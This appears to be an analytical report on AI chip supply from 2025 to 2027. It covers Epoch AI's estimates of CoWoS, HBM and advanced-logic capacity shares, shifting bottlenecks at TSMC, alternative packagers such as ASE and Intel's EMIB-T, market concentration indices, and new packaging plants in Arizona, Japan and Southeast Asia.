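Epoch AI first estimates the supply of CoWoS, logic wafers and HBM. For CoWoS, it takes the year-end estimates and assumes that capacity grew linearly between them. Growth from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month over 2025 gives an average of nearly 54,000, or about 645,000 wafers for the year. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed wafer price. TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each makes 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then scales this up to a world total using TSMC's 90 percent share. It measures HBM in dollars, dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share, and checks the result against Micron's figures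 for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates demand from the number of chips each designer sold, which it infers mostly from company revenue, typical prices and the likely mix of products. It then adds chips made but not yet sold. The largest corrections are for NVIDIA. When the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China, the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divides that by the cost of making one H20 and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with independent reports. It also counts about 700,000 H200s that NVIDIA reportedly held at the end of 2025.

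The model then converts chips into wafers:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S and a somewhat lower yield for CoWoS-L. It calculates the number of packages per wafer from the sizes of the dies and memory stacks.

Epoch AI also matches each chip to the quarter in which its parts used capacity. Because chips are sold about eight weeks after packaging, it assigns two-thirds of a quarter's sales to the previous quarter's CoWoS and HBM capacity. For logic wafers, it first used a lag of 16 weeks and later shortened it to 10, counting each wafer when TSMC finishes it. As a result, chip sales are compared with TSMC's output in later months, when it was making more wafers.

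Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times in a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain input a triangular distribution, defined by a low, a most likely and a high value. Each run draws these inputs at random and independently of one another, and Epoch AI reports the median result with a 90 percent interval.

The simulation draws its inputs independently, so their errors can cancel out, but real errors may not. If the model assumed 16 packages per wafer for every chip and the true number was 15, correcting the number would raise the designers' estimated use of CoWoS by almost 7 percent, and a share of 87 percent would become 93 percent. The simulation also assumes that capacity grows in a straight line between year-end estimates. If TSMC opened much of its new capacity late in the year, the supply figure would be too high, and running the model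 more times would not correct it.

Epoch AI finds that its estimates are close to those of other analysts. It estimates that NVIDIA used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD's use in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 55,000 wafers and JP Morgan 52,000. The estimates for Google's use in 2025 differ more, with 81,000 wafers from Epoch AI and 96,000 from JP Morgan, perhaps because JP Morgan counts all orders from Google's partner Broadcom. SemiWiki's estimates of market share also match Epoch AI's, but that comparison is not fully independent because SemiWiki also supplied the capacity figures.

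### What the shares prove

The 2025 shares given earlier for the four designers, over 90 percent of CoWoS and HBM but about 12 percent of advanced logic, come from Epoch AI's first analysis. The later version of the model gives similar shares, about 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of advanced logic. The logic share fell almost entirely because the estimate of supply rose from between 3.2 and 3.5 million wafers to about 3.8 million.

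A high share does prove that accelerator production could not have grown much by taking capacity from other products. If the four designers already had 87 percent of CoWoS capacity, taking the rest would have given them only 15 percent more. The same calculation gives 11 percent for HBM and 900 percent for logic wafers. Any large increase in accelerator production therefore required new packaging and memory capacity.

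A high share alone does not prove a shortage, and the model is more useful for detecting spare capacity in CoWoS than in HBM. Epoch AI divides CoWoS use by estimated capacity, so idle lines should lower the share. But it divides HBM use by HBM sales, so the share would stay close to 90 percent even if a memory maker left half its lines idle, since most of what it sold would still go to AI companies. Evidence of an HBM shortage has to come from elsewhere, such as SK hynix and Micron having sold out for the year.

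In the quarterly results, which are more informative than the annual ones, the four designers' share of CoWoS was 98 percent in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then fell to between 83 and 86 percent. According to Epoch AI's figures, capacity grew by about 70 percent between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, which implies that the four designers' use grew by only about 45 percent. Their share of HBM rose from 64 percent to 97 percent over the same period.

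The limit on production seems to have been CoWoS in the winter of 2024–25 and increasingly HBM towards the end of 2025. If packaging had been the only limit throughout 2025, the designers should have used the new capacity as fast as TSMC opened it, and by these estimates they did not. Packaging was still not plentiful in late 2025. Epoch AI mentions industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained in short supply, so an average over both versions hides a shortage of the one that mattered most.

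This reading has weaknesses too. The 13 to 17 percent of CoWoS supply left unaccounted for includes chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track, so not all of it was idle. Epoch AI calls its CoWoS estimate for the first quarter of 2025 fragile, because many runs of the simulation put demand above supply. The HBM figure for the last quarter depends heavily on how much of NVIDIA's inventory belongs to that quarter. The annual totals are firmer, and almost none of the runs put the four designers' use of CoWoS above supply for 2025 as a whole.

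Chinese purchases also affect the memory figures. In late 2024, about 36 percent of HBM by value went to buyers outside the four designers. Epoch AI links this to stockpiling before American controls on HBM took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped some seven million stacks to China that month. The controls later left more memory for American designers, which explains part of the rise in their share.

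### From wafers to accelerators

Wafers per month are a poor guide to the number of accelerators, because packages keep getting larger. Epoch AI's method converts between the two.

A package like Blackwell's has two processor dies, each near the reticle limit, and eight memory stacks, which Epoch AI assumes measure 11 by 11 millimetres each. The dies and stacks cover about 2,700 square millimetres in total. With some room between them, they fit on an interposer of 3.5 reticles, or about 2,900 square millimetres using TSMC's figure for reticle area. A square interposer of that area measures 54 millimetres on a side, and 16 of them fit on a wafer in a regular grid if the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable.

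At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC would process 1.56 million wafers a year. With 16 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, that would produce 23.7 million good packages. This is a ceiling, since it assumes that TSMC runs at the full rate for twelve months and packages only chips of this size. Only nine interposers of 5.5 reticles fit on a wafer, so at that size the same capacity would produce 13.3 million good packages.

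| Wafers per month | Interposer size | Packages per wafer | Good packages per year | Interposer area per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 3.5 reticles | 16 | 23.7 million | 83 million reticles |
| 130,000 | 5.5 reticles | 9 | 13.3 million | 73 million reticles |
| 200,000 | 5.5 reticles | 9 | 20.5 million | 113 million reticles |
| 260,000 | 14 reticles | 3 | 8.9 million | 124 million reticles |

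If every customer moved from 3.5 to 5.5 reticles, TSMC would need about 231,000 wafers a month to make as many packages as before, which is more than it would have even after the whole expansion planned for 2027. The last row is an extreme case, because most packages in 2028 will be smaller than 14 reticles.

However, counting packages overstates the loss. A larger package contains more silicon and memory and does more work, so total interposer area is a better measure of what customers receive. That area increases by 36 percent from the first row to the third, while the number of wafers increases by 54 percent. The difference is waste at the wafer's edge. Most of the new capacity still goes into accelerators, though into fewer and more powerful ones.

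Large packages also take up capacity in a way the table leaves out. *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that larger chips and more HBM stacks reduce the number of units a packaging tool can process per hour and make testing take longer. A line that could handle 10,000 wafers a month of Hopper-era packages may therefore handle fewer wafers of the newest ones. Published capacity figures rarely specify which package they are based on.

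Accelerators also face more competition for CoWoS. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD's share will grow in 2027 and NVIDIA's will shrink, because AI agents also increase demand for ordinary processors. If that happens, the accelerator designers' share of CoWoS could fall while the shortage persists, and a share like Epoch AI's would be a worse indicator of the shortage than it was in 2025.

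### Whether the bottleneck has moved

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's chips could fill. C.C. Wei answered that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". This is good evidence that customers wanted more from TSMC than it could make. But Wei was comparing chips with electricity, not wafers with packaging, so his remark is weak evidence about which of TSMC's production steps limited supply.

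Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC then planned to invest in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC would try to get more wafers out of its existing fabs, partly by converting 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production. Even if CoWoS capacity grows by half in 2027, TSMC will have few new fabs to supply it with dies.

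SemiAnalysis goes further and names 3-nanometre wafers as the main constraint. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* summarises the argument. In 2026, NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving their accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run that process at more than 100 percent of its nominal capacity in the second half of the year, partly by sending production steps to other fabs. It also expected AI chips to take just under 60 percent of the process's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

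These numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's finding that accelerators used a tenth of advanced logic. Epoch AI combines 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, and in 2025 most accelerators still used the 5-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis looks only at 3-nanometre wafers, a year later, and may include other AI-related chips. At a share of 60 percent, AI companies could still get two-thirds more 3-nanometre wafers by displacing all other customers. At 86 percent they could get only 16 percent more, about the same as for CoWoS in 2025, and 3-nanometre fabrication would have lost the flexibility that kept it from being a bottleneck.

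By a rough calculation, TSMC's capacity to make advanced dies now closely matches its capacity to package them. A wafer holds at most 64 dies of full reticle size. Epoch AI assumes that 50 to 85 percent of advanced dies work, so one wafer yields 32 to 54 good dies, enough for 16 to 27 packages with two dies each. To fill 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month with 3.5-reticle packages, TSMC would need between 76,000 and 130,000 wafers a month from its 3-nanometre process. It made about 133,000 a month at the end of 2025. With 60 percent of that, or 80,000 wafers, TSMC would run out of dies before it ran out of packaging capacity unless yields were near the top of the range.

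Larger packages reverse the result. If each package still had two compute dies but took up 5.5 reticles, 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month would need only 66,000 to 113,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometre process. Even if 3-nanometre output stayed at its end-of-2025 level, an 86 percent share would give AI companies about 115,000 wafers a month in 2027, so packaging would be the tighter step. The calculation ignores smaller dies and chips on other processes, so it cannot settle which step is the bottleneck, but it shows that the answer depends partly on how designers divide a package between processors and memory. It also suggests that neither step has much spare capacity.

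TSMC tries to keep its packaging capacity matched to its chip production. Idle packaging lines and finished dies that nobody can package both waste money, which is why Morgan Stanley raised its CoWoS forecast when TSMC added 3-nanometre capacity. A company that plans both steps together will tend to run short of both at once, and small planning errors will determine which is scarcer in any given quarter.

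The memory shortage may be harder to relieve, and TSMC does not control memory supply. The Decoder reports that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4. When memory companies make more HBM, they make less memory for phones and computers. Higher memory prices then reduce phone sales, which frees 3-nanometre wafers for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now going into phones would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. However, each of those GPUs would also need HBM.

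### Prices and lead times in autumn 2026

Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that packaging was still scarce. According to Chen, CoWoS was still in short supply in September. In June, TrendForce had relayed investors' estimates that demand for CoWoS exceeded supply by around 20 percent and that the gap would shrink to about 10 percent by the end of the year. TrendForce itself expected the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027.

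On 27 October, several outlets reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 10 to 20 percent. Most of them repeat the same story. 许 attributes it to the Commercial Times, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* attributes it to TrendForce, which had cited supply-chain sources and local media. TSMC had not confirmed the story.

The price rise, even if true, would be weak evidence of scarcity. On Bernstein's estimate of what CoWoS costs, a 20 percent increase adds at most $200 to the cost of a Rubin-class accelerator, a tiny part of its price, so hardly any customer would order fewer chips because of it. TSMC could probably charge far more, but its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic", and that recent increases had only covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour. A supplier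 that rations by allocation can have a severe shortage without raising prices sharply, and it can raise prices for unrelated reasons. TrendForce reported in July that TSMC's wafer prices were also going up, so the increase is not specific to packaging.

Equipment lead times are also hard to interpret. 金融界's *AI需求致封测产能紧张，台积电拟上调CoWoS封装报价最高20%* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the October story, puts the wait at six to eight months, up from three to six. But Chen had already reported a wait of at least seven to nine months in July. The two figures may refer to different tools, so they don't establish that the wait became shorter. Both imply that a packager needs at least half a year to add much capacity, which is still quicker than building a fab.

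Wei's comments in October were about wafers. He said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their forecasts as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). By then, 张 reported, TSMC had decided to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, so this decision is stronger evidence of a lasting wafer shortage than Wei's comments.

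By late 2026, 3-nanometre wafers and HBM probably limited accelerator output at least as much as packaging did, although CoWoS was still in short supply. In early 2025, a designer that found a second source of packaging could have made more accelerators fairly quickly, because logic wafers were available at a price. In 2027, the same designer will also have to find 3-nanometre dies, nearly all of which come from TSMC.

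## Other firms that package AI chips

A chip designer that cannot get enough CoWoS capacity can turn to an OSAT or to Intel. According to the June estimate relayed by TrendForce, TSMC's OSAT partners will have 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity in 2026, more than 40 percent of TSMC's own. Their usefulness as an alternative depends on which part of the process they perform.

### Which steps the partners perform

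TSMC has long outsourced some of the on-substrate work, mounting finished modules on their substrates, to OSATs, which had years of practice at similar work on ordinary processors. An OSAT that does only this step frees TSMC's staff and floor space, but it can't start until TSMC completes the harder chip-on-wafer step and sends it the modules.

Counts of wafers per month do not distinguish between the two steps. A wafer that goes through chip-on-wafer at TSMC and on-substrate at an OSAT uses capacity at both firms, so adding their capacities counts it twice. TrendForce's estimate combines all the partners and both steps in one figure. The partners could have the capacity to do both steps on 60,000 wafers a month, or on almost none.

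ASE, the largest OSAT, is the most likely to offer the complete process, either itself or through its subsidiary SPIL. The Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported in September that ASE was taking CoWoS orders that TSMC lacked the capacity to fill, and that AMD's new Venice chip was adding to ASE's work (*吃下台積電CoWoS外溢訂單！「這大廠」Q2獲利年增180% 目標價上看862元*). Venice is a server processor, not an accelerator. ASE's August revenue was 46 percent higher than a year earlier, but that figure covers the whole group.

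ASE's investment is better evidence of its intentions. In October it raised its 2026 capital spending by $1 billion to a record $11.5 billion, along with its revenue target for advanced packaging, according to 三立新聞網's *先進封裝需求強勁！「這大廠」喊Q4營收增8% 目標價上看800元* (2026). TSMC planned to put 10 to 20 percent of a budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, into packaging, testing, mask making and other items, its finance chief said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). ASE's budget also has to pay for ordinary packaging and testing, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a company spending on this scale can afford chip-on-wafer lines. Its chief executive, Tien Wu, said in August that ASE could not satisfy its customers no matter how it built and rushed new plants (ETtoday's *日月光吳田玉：別說世界非台灣不可* (2026)). None of this establishes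 that ASE or SPIL already mounts accelerator dies on interposers in volume.

The evidence on Amkor is thinner. Its 2018 slides show that it knew how to do chip-on-wafer work, and AsiaAI.FYI names it and UMC as beneficiaries of TSMC's overflow. UMC is a foundry that has sold interposers to OSATs, so its role here is more likely to be making interposers than mounting dies on them. 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) links GlobalFoundries, another foundry, to TSMC's search for more help with CoWoS. GlobalFoundries' role is unclear, but it might also make interposers rather than mount dies.

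Samsung fabricates processors, makes HBM and packages chips, so in principle it could produce an accelerator without TSMC. So far, its gains from the CoWoS shortage are market speculation. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel's EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) mentions this speculation but doesn't name a Samsung customer.

| Firm | Likely part in accelerator packaging | Evidence of chip-on-wafer work in volume |
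|---|---|---|
| ASE and SPIL | on-substrate, probably some complete CoWoS-type work | indirect: overflow orders and heavy investment |
| Amkor | on-substrate, possibly more | its own process from 2018, but no volumes |
| UMC | interposers | none |
| GlobalFoundries | possibly interposers | none |
| Samsung | complete packages of its own design | speculation about future orders |

TSMC is therefore the only firm for which there is direct evidence of high-volume chip-on-wafer production for leading accelerators. ASE probably does some. 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳重金擴產！「5檔」最夯金雞母！* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang announced in October that NVIDIA would use prepayments to expand capacity at packaging and test firms. Stockbrokers picked five likely beneficiaries, including ASE, Powertech and KYEC. Some are mainly test companies, so part of the money may go to testing. If the prepayments reserve the new capacity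 for NVIDIA, as prepayments usually do, it may be unavailable to smaller chip designers.

### Intel's customers for EMIB-T

Intel is a more serious rival because EMIB-T needs neither TSMC's interposers nor its packaging lines. Luke James of Tom's Hardware calls EMIB the only credible second source (*Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, 2026).

The firmest evidence is an on-the-record statement from a customer, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. It said on its summer earnings call that its second-generation data-centre chip uses EMIB, that the yield was already very good, and that mass production was on schedule for 2028, according to *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026). However, MediaTek gave no yield figure, and it had a reason to sound confident because it was talking to its own shareholders.

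Google is the largest reported customer. It has used CoWoS for its TPU accelerators since the third generation, and moved to CoWoS-L for the seventh and eighth (TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026)). On 1 July, SemiAnalysis said that the next generation, code-named Humufish, would use Intel's EMIB-T instead (龙, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*). Two weeks later, TechNews still treated the story as unproven. By late August, Liu described Google's choice as confirmed (*Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*, 2026). The volume, more than three million TPUs in 2028, has still only been reported in the press.

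Google and MediaTek may not be separate customers here. MediaTek works on Google's TPUs, and both stories are about a chip that Intel will package in 2028. If it is the same chip, Intel has one large order that several news stories describe.

The evidence for other EMIB customers is weaker. TrendForce, citing the technology site Wccftech, lists Amazon's Trainium 3 and NVIDIA's Feynman as potential users. But TrendForce also expects Feynman to be the first product on CoPoS, TSMC's panel process. NVIDIA could package different versions of Feynman in different ways, or it may still be considering both processes, which could explain the reports about each. James reports that SK hynix is testing EMIB with its HBM. A successful test would make it easier for Intel's customers to use SK hynix memory, but it wouldn't mean that any of them had placed an order.

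Even if the Google report is accurate, the order is modest relative to TSMC's capacity. TSMC would need about 16,000 wafers a month to supply three million good packages in a year at 16 packages per wafer, the figure for a 3.5-reticle interposer. It would need about 28,000 at nine per wafer, the figure for a 5.5-reticle interposer. That is 6 to 11 percent of the 260,000 wafers a month forecast for TSMC in 2028, though the order could be most of a product generation for Google.

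Intel also has to make EMIB-T in volume, and SemiAnalysis points out that its bridges, which carry power, are harder to make at scale than ordinary ones. At the reported yield of 90 percent, Intel would ruin about 330,000 packages in making three million good ones, compared with about 60,000 at TSMC's 98 percent. MediaTek's shares fell to their lowest in nearly two months on 30 October. 三立新聞網's *魏哲家曾盼台積電追上「它」！聯發科法說當日重挫 網笑CC金口成真* (2026) attributes the drop to a fall in American shares and to doubts about advanced packaging yields. The drop is weak evidence about the yields themselves, but MediaTek's assurance in the summer had evidently not settled investors' doubts.

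If Intel is late, Google's fallback is CoWoS, according to SemiAnalysis. James describes the CoWoS lines as sold out through 2027, so Google could not count on getting much capacity at short notice.

### Why TSMC welcomed a competitor

On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked C.C. Wei how the company would respond to Intel's EMIB-T. Wei replied, "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He said he hoped EMIB-T would succeed because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which make up most of its business.

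TSMC has good reason to welcome Intel's packaging during a shortage, when it can sell more dies than it can package, and to compete with Intel afterwards. On Epoch AI's price assumptions, TSMC earns roughly $740 to $1,250 from the two compute dies in a Blackwell-sized package if it makes them on its 3-nanometre process, and about $1,060 from the packaging. When TSMC's packaging lines are full, an accelerator that Intel packages brings TSMC the revenue from the dies without reducing its packaging revenue. When the lines have room, TSMC loses about $1,060 in packaging revenue on each accelerator that Intel packages instead.

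Wei's argument was already weaker than it sounded, because 3-nanometre wafers were scarce too. If TSMC can sell every wafer it makes, extra packaging at Intel mostly changes which customer gets the dies. It still helps TSMC a little, because designers can buy wafers even when they have no packaging slot at TSMC. TSMC also risked little by being gracious about a rival that could not yet relieve the shortage.

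In October Wei sounded less relaxed. He said TSMC had no intention of leaving business opportunities to others and wanted to win every one it could (张). He said this at the end of his prepared remarks on capacity, just after listing new 3-nanometre fabs, and was not discussing packaging, so it does not necessarily show a change of mind about Intel since July. When an analyst later asked whether TSMC would take over packaging work that a competitor failed to deliver, he did not answer directly and said that getting customers' products to market came first. He had given much the same answer in July, when an analyst asked what TSMC would do if customers ran into trouble with EMIB-T.

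The October statement does fit TSMC's longer-term interests. The company plans 13 fabs for advanced processes and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six more plants abroad, all of which will need orders. It could also lose wafer orders to Intel. Wei said in July that adopting a new chipmaking technology takes about five years of test chips and joint work. A designer that sends its packaging to Intel begins working with Intel's engineers and might later try Intel's fabs. TSMC would then lose the wafer revenue that Wei expected EMIB-T to bring.

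*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard the October call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly. Wei's comments on Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, support that interpretation. He said that various arrangements for TSMC to use capacity there were possible, but that TSMC would have to run the plant. TSMC seems willing to let others add capacity but would rather control how they use it.

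### How concentrated the capacity is

A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 1, and two equal firms score 0.5. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 0.18 (1,800 on their scale).

The midpoints of TrendForce's ranges for the end of 2026 are 130,000 wafers a month for TSMC and 55,000 for its OSAT partners, or shares of 70 and 30 percent. If the partners act as one independent firm, the index is 0.70² + 0.30², or about 0.58. If they are two equal firms, the index falls to 0.54. If they count as part of TSMC, it is 1, because the calculation leaves out Intel, which has no published capacity in comparable units.

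The published forecast for 2027 covers only TSMC, at about 200,000 wafers a month, so the other figures in the table are assumptions. The partners' figure is 85,000, which assumes they grow at the same rate as TSMC. Intel's figure assumes it installs the equivalent of 28,000 by the end of 2027. That is the upper estimate of the capacity Google's reported order for 2028 would require.

| | Partners as one independent firm | Partners as two equal firms | Partners as part of TSMC |
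|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, without Intel | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| End of 2027, with Intel | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

All six results are far above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Treating the subcontractors as one independent firm instead of part of TSMC lowers the 2027 index by 0.35. The expansion from 2026 to 2027 has a smaller effect, lowering the index by 0.09 in the first column and 0.16 in the last.

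All of that yearly decline comes from Intel. The partners grow as fast as TSMC in this example, so without Intel the index would be the same in 2027 as in 2026. If the partners instead doubled their capacity to 110,000, the first column would fall further, to 0.46, and the last would rise slightly, to 0.85, because TSMC's group would have grown relative to Intel. An expansion at ASE can therefore look like diffusion or continued concentration, depending on whether ASE could act without TSMC.

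The first two columns are more accurate for a designer waiting for accelerators, provided that the partners perform the whole process, because extra capacity at ASE means extra chips no matter who controls it. A government that wants to know whether a refusal by TSMC would be effective can more safely rely on the last column. If the partners perform only the on-substrate step, they have no chip-on-wafer capacity, and the first two columns understate TSMC's control of that step. With only TSMC and Intel counted, the 2027 index would be about 0.78.

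### Suppliers that still depend on TSMC

Reports of orders can exaggerate how far packaging has spread. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's account of its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several designers may each plan to win the same business, so their forecasts add up to more than the market will buy. A designer may also reserve capacity at two packagers for a single product, as Google might if it wants CoWoS as a backup. A customer that reserves Intel capacity in 2026 for use in 2028 can also change its mind before then.

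A new supplier with a firm order may still depend on TSMC. An OSAT working on CoWoS overflow may follow TSMC's process and design rules, use equipment settings that TSMC has approved, and receive modules that TSMC has already assembled. TSMC could end that work by no longer sending it. An OSAT that had its own process and got its interposers from UMC would be harder for TSMC to stop, and a chip designer could contract with it directly.

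A chip designer that moved its packaging from TSMC to Intel would still need dies. TSMC makes the compute dies for AMD's Venice, and Wei's case for welcoming EMIB-T assumed that TSMC would also make the dies Intel packages. In that case, if Intel succeeded, customers that switched would no longer depend on TSMC for packaging, but TSMC could still refuse them wafers. A designer would have a fully separate source only if another foundry, such as Intel or Samsung, also made its dies, and moving a design to another foundry takes years longer than moving its packaging.

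## Plants in Arizona, Japan and Southeast Asia

TSMC has made advanced dies in the United States since late 2024, but it still packages accelerators in Taiwan. Amkor expects to start production in early 2028 at an Arizona plant that could do comparable work, and TSMC expects to have its own packaging plant running there before 2029. Japan has a research centre and a pilot line. Southeast Asia has many packaging plants, most of which do simpler work.

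The table lists the main sites outside China, with three chip fabs for comparison. "CoWoS-class" means joining processor dies and HBM through very fine wiring, as CoWoS and EMIB do. Companies usually announce one cost for a whole campus and rarely give packaging capacity in wafers.

| Site | Announced | Construction began | Production | Cost | Size or capacity | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
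| TSMC Phoenix, first fab | May 2020 | April 2021 | late 2024 | $12 billion at first | not given | 4-nanometre fabrication |
| TSMC Phoenix, second fab | by December 2022 | 2022 | due third quarter of 2027, originally 2026 | about $40 billion with the first | not given | 3-nanometre fabrication |
| TSMC Phoenix, first packaging plant | March 2025 | by April 2026 | expected before 2029 | part of $265 billion | not given | CoWoS |
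| Amkor Peoria, Arizona | November 2023 | October 2025 | due early 2028, originally late 2025 to late 2026 | $7 billion, originally $2 billion | up to 750,000 sq ft of clean room | phone-chip packaging, possibly CoWoS |
| Intel Rio Rancho, New Mexico | May 2021 | late 2021 | opened January 2024 | $3.5 billion | not given | EMIB and die stacking |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | late 2021 | April 2022 | late 2024 | $8.6 billion | 55,000 wafers a month | older fabrication processes |
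| TSMC Tsukuba, Japan | 2021 | 2021 | opened June 2022 | about ¥37 billion | research only | packaging research |
| Rapidus Chitose, Japan | April 2024 | October 2024 | pilot line due 2026 | ¥53.5 billion subsidy in first year | pilot line | CoWoS-class development |
| Intel Penang, Malaysia | December 2021 | by 2022 | originally due 2024, nearly built by late 2025 | $7 billion over ten years | not given | die stacking and other advanced work |
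| ASE Penang, Malaysia | 2022 | November 2022 | newest plant opened February 2025 | $300 million | 3.4 million sq ft for the whole site | mostly simpler assembly |
| Amkor Bac Ninh, Vietnam | November 2021 | 2022 | opened October 2023 | $1.6 billion by 2035 | 200,000 sq m of clean room when complete | small modules and memory |
| Micron Singapore | January 2025 | January 2025 | due 2026 | about $7 billion | not given | HBM packaging |
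| TSMC Zhunan, Taiwan | 2020 | 2020 | opened June 2023 | not given | over 1 million wafers a year, all processes | several advanced processes |
| TSMC Tainan, Taiwan | August 2024 | converted building | due late 2025 | about $530 million for the building | not given | CoWoS |
| TSMC Chiayi, Taiwan, first two plants | March 2024 | May 2024 | by July 2026 | not given | not given | advanced packaging |
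| TSMC Chiayi, Taiwan, three more plants | July 2026 | July 2026 | not given | not given | site of about 90 hectares | advanced packaging |

### TSMC's order of building in Phoenix

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion site and has since raised the planned investment to $265 billion, according to TSMC's page on the project. It built the chip fabs first and missed some of its dates for them. In December 2022, it scheduled 4-nanometre production for 2024 and 3-nanometre production for 2026 (TSMC, 2022). In the summer of 2023, it postponed the first fab to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, but the fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

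The second fab is about a year late. Builders finished the structure in 2025, but Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment would not move in until the fourth quarter of 2026. According to 张, TSMC now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than it had planned at the start of the year. That would be about nine months after the equipment arrives.

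Chen says tools will be moved into the third fab in September 2027. At the second fab's pace, it would reach volume production in mid-2028, well before TSMC's public target of the end of the decade. But it may take longer because it will use newer processes.

TSMC added packaging to its Arizona plans in March 2025, when it announced two packaging plants as part of a $100 billion expansion. C.C. Wei said on TSMC's January 2026 earnings call that the company was still applying for permits to build the first one. In April, a spokesperson confirmed that early construction had begun on that plant and on the fourth fab (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). By then, TSMC had been making chips in Phoenix for more than a year.

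On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. The company said its two Phoenix campuses, covering 2,000 acres, would make chips on processes down to A14, supported by on-site packaging, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). It gave no date for the packaging and did not specify which packaging lines would handle which chips, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company hoped to be among the first to use A14 and advanced packaging in the United States. Her statement is evidence that TSMC has a willing customer, but TSMC has no public date for A14 in Phoenix either.

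The number of packaging plants is also uncertain. Before July 2026, TSMC planned six fabs and two packaging plants. It then added $100 billion to its planned investment. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts four more facilities, for a total of 12. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) treats all four as fabs, which would make ten fabs and only two packaging plants. But Wei told investors on TSMC's July call that the money would also pay for packaging, and that his figure of "four or more" new plants included both fabs and packaging plants. Wei is the better authority on his own company's plans. He said there was no firm schedule, so the extra packaging plants will probably have little effect on supply before 2030.

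### Amkor's late start in Peoria

Amkor announced its Arizona plant in November 2023 and said the first phase would be ready for production in two to three years. It named Apple as the first and largest customer. In August 2025, Amkor exchanged its original site in Peoria, a suburb of Phoenix, for a larger one nearby, and broke ground that October. It now expects to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028.

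The delay came almost entirely before construction. Amkor broke ground 22 months after announcing the project and plans to start production about 28 months after that. If it had started building immediately, the same construction time would have brought the plant into production around March 2026, within the period it first promised. The project also grew from $2 billion to $7 billion and from 500,000 square feet of clean room to as much as 750,000, so the plant due in 2028 differs somewhat from the one Amkor promised in 2023.

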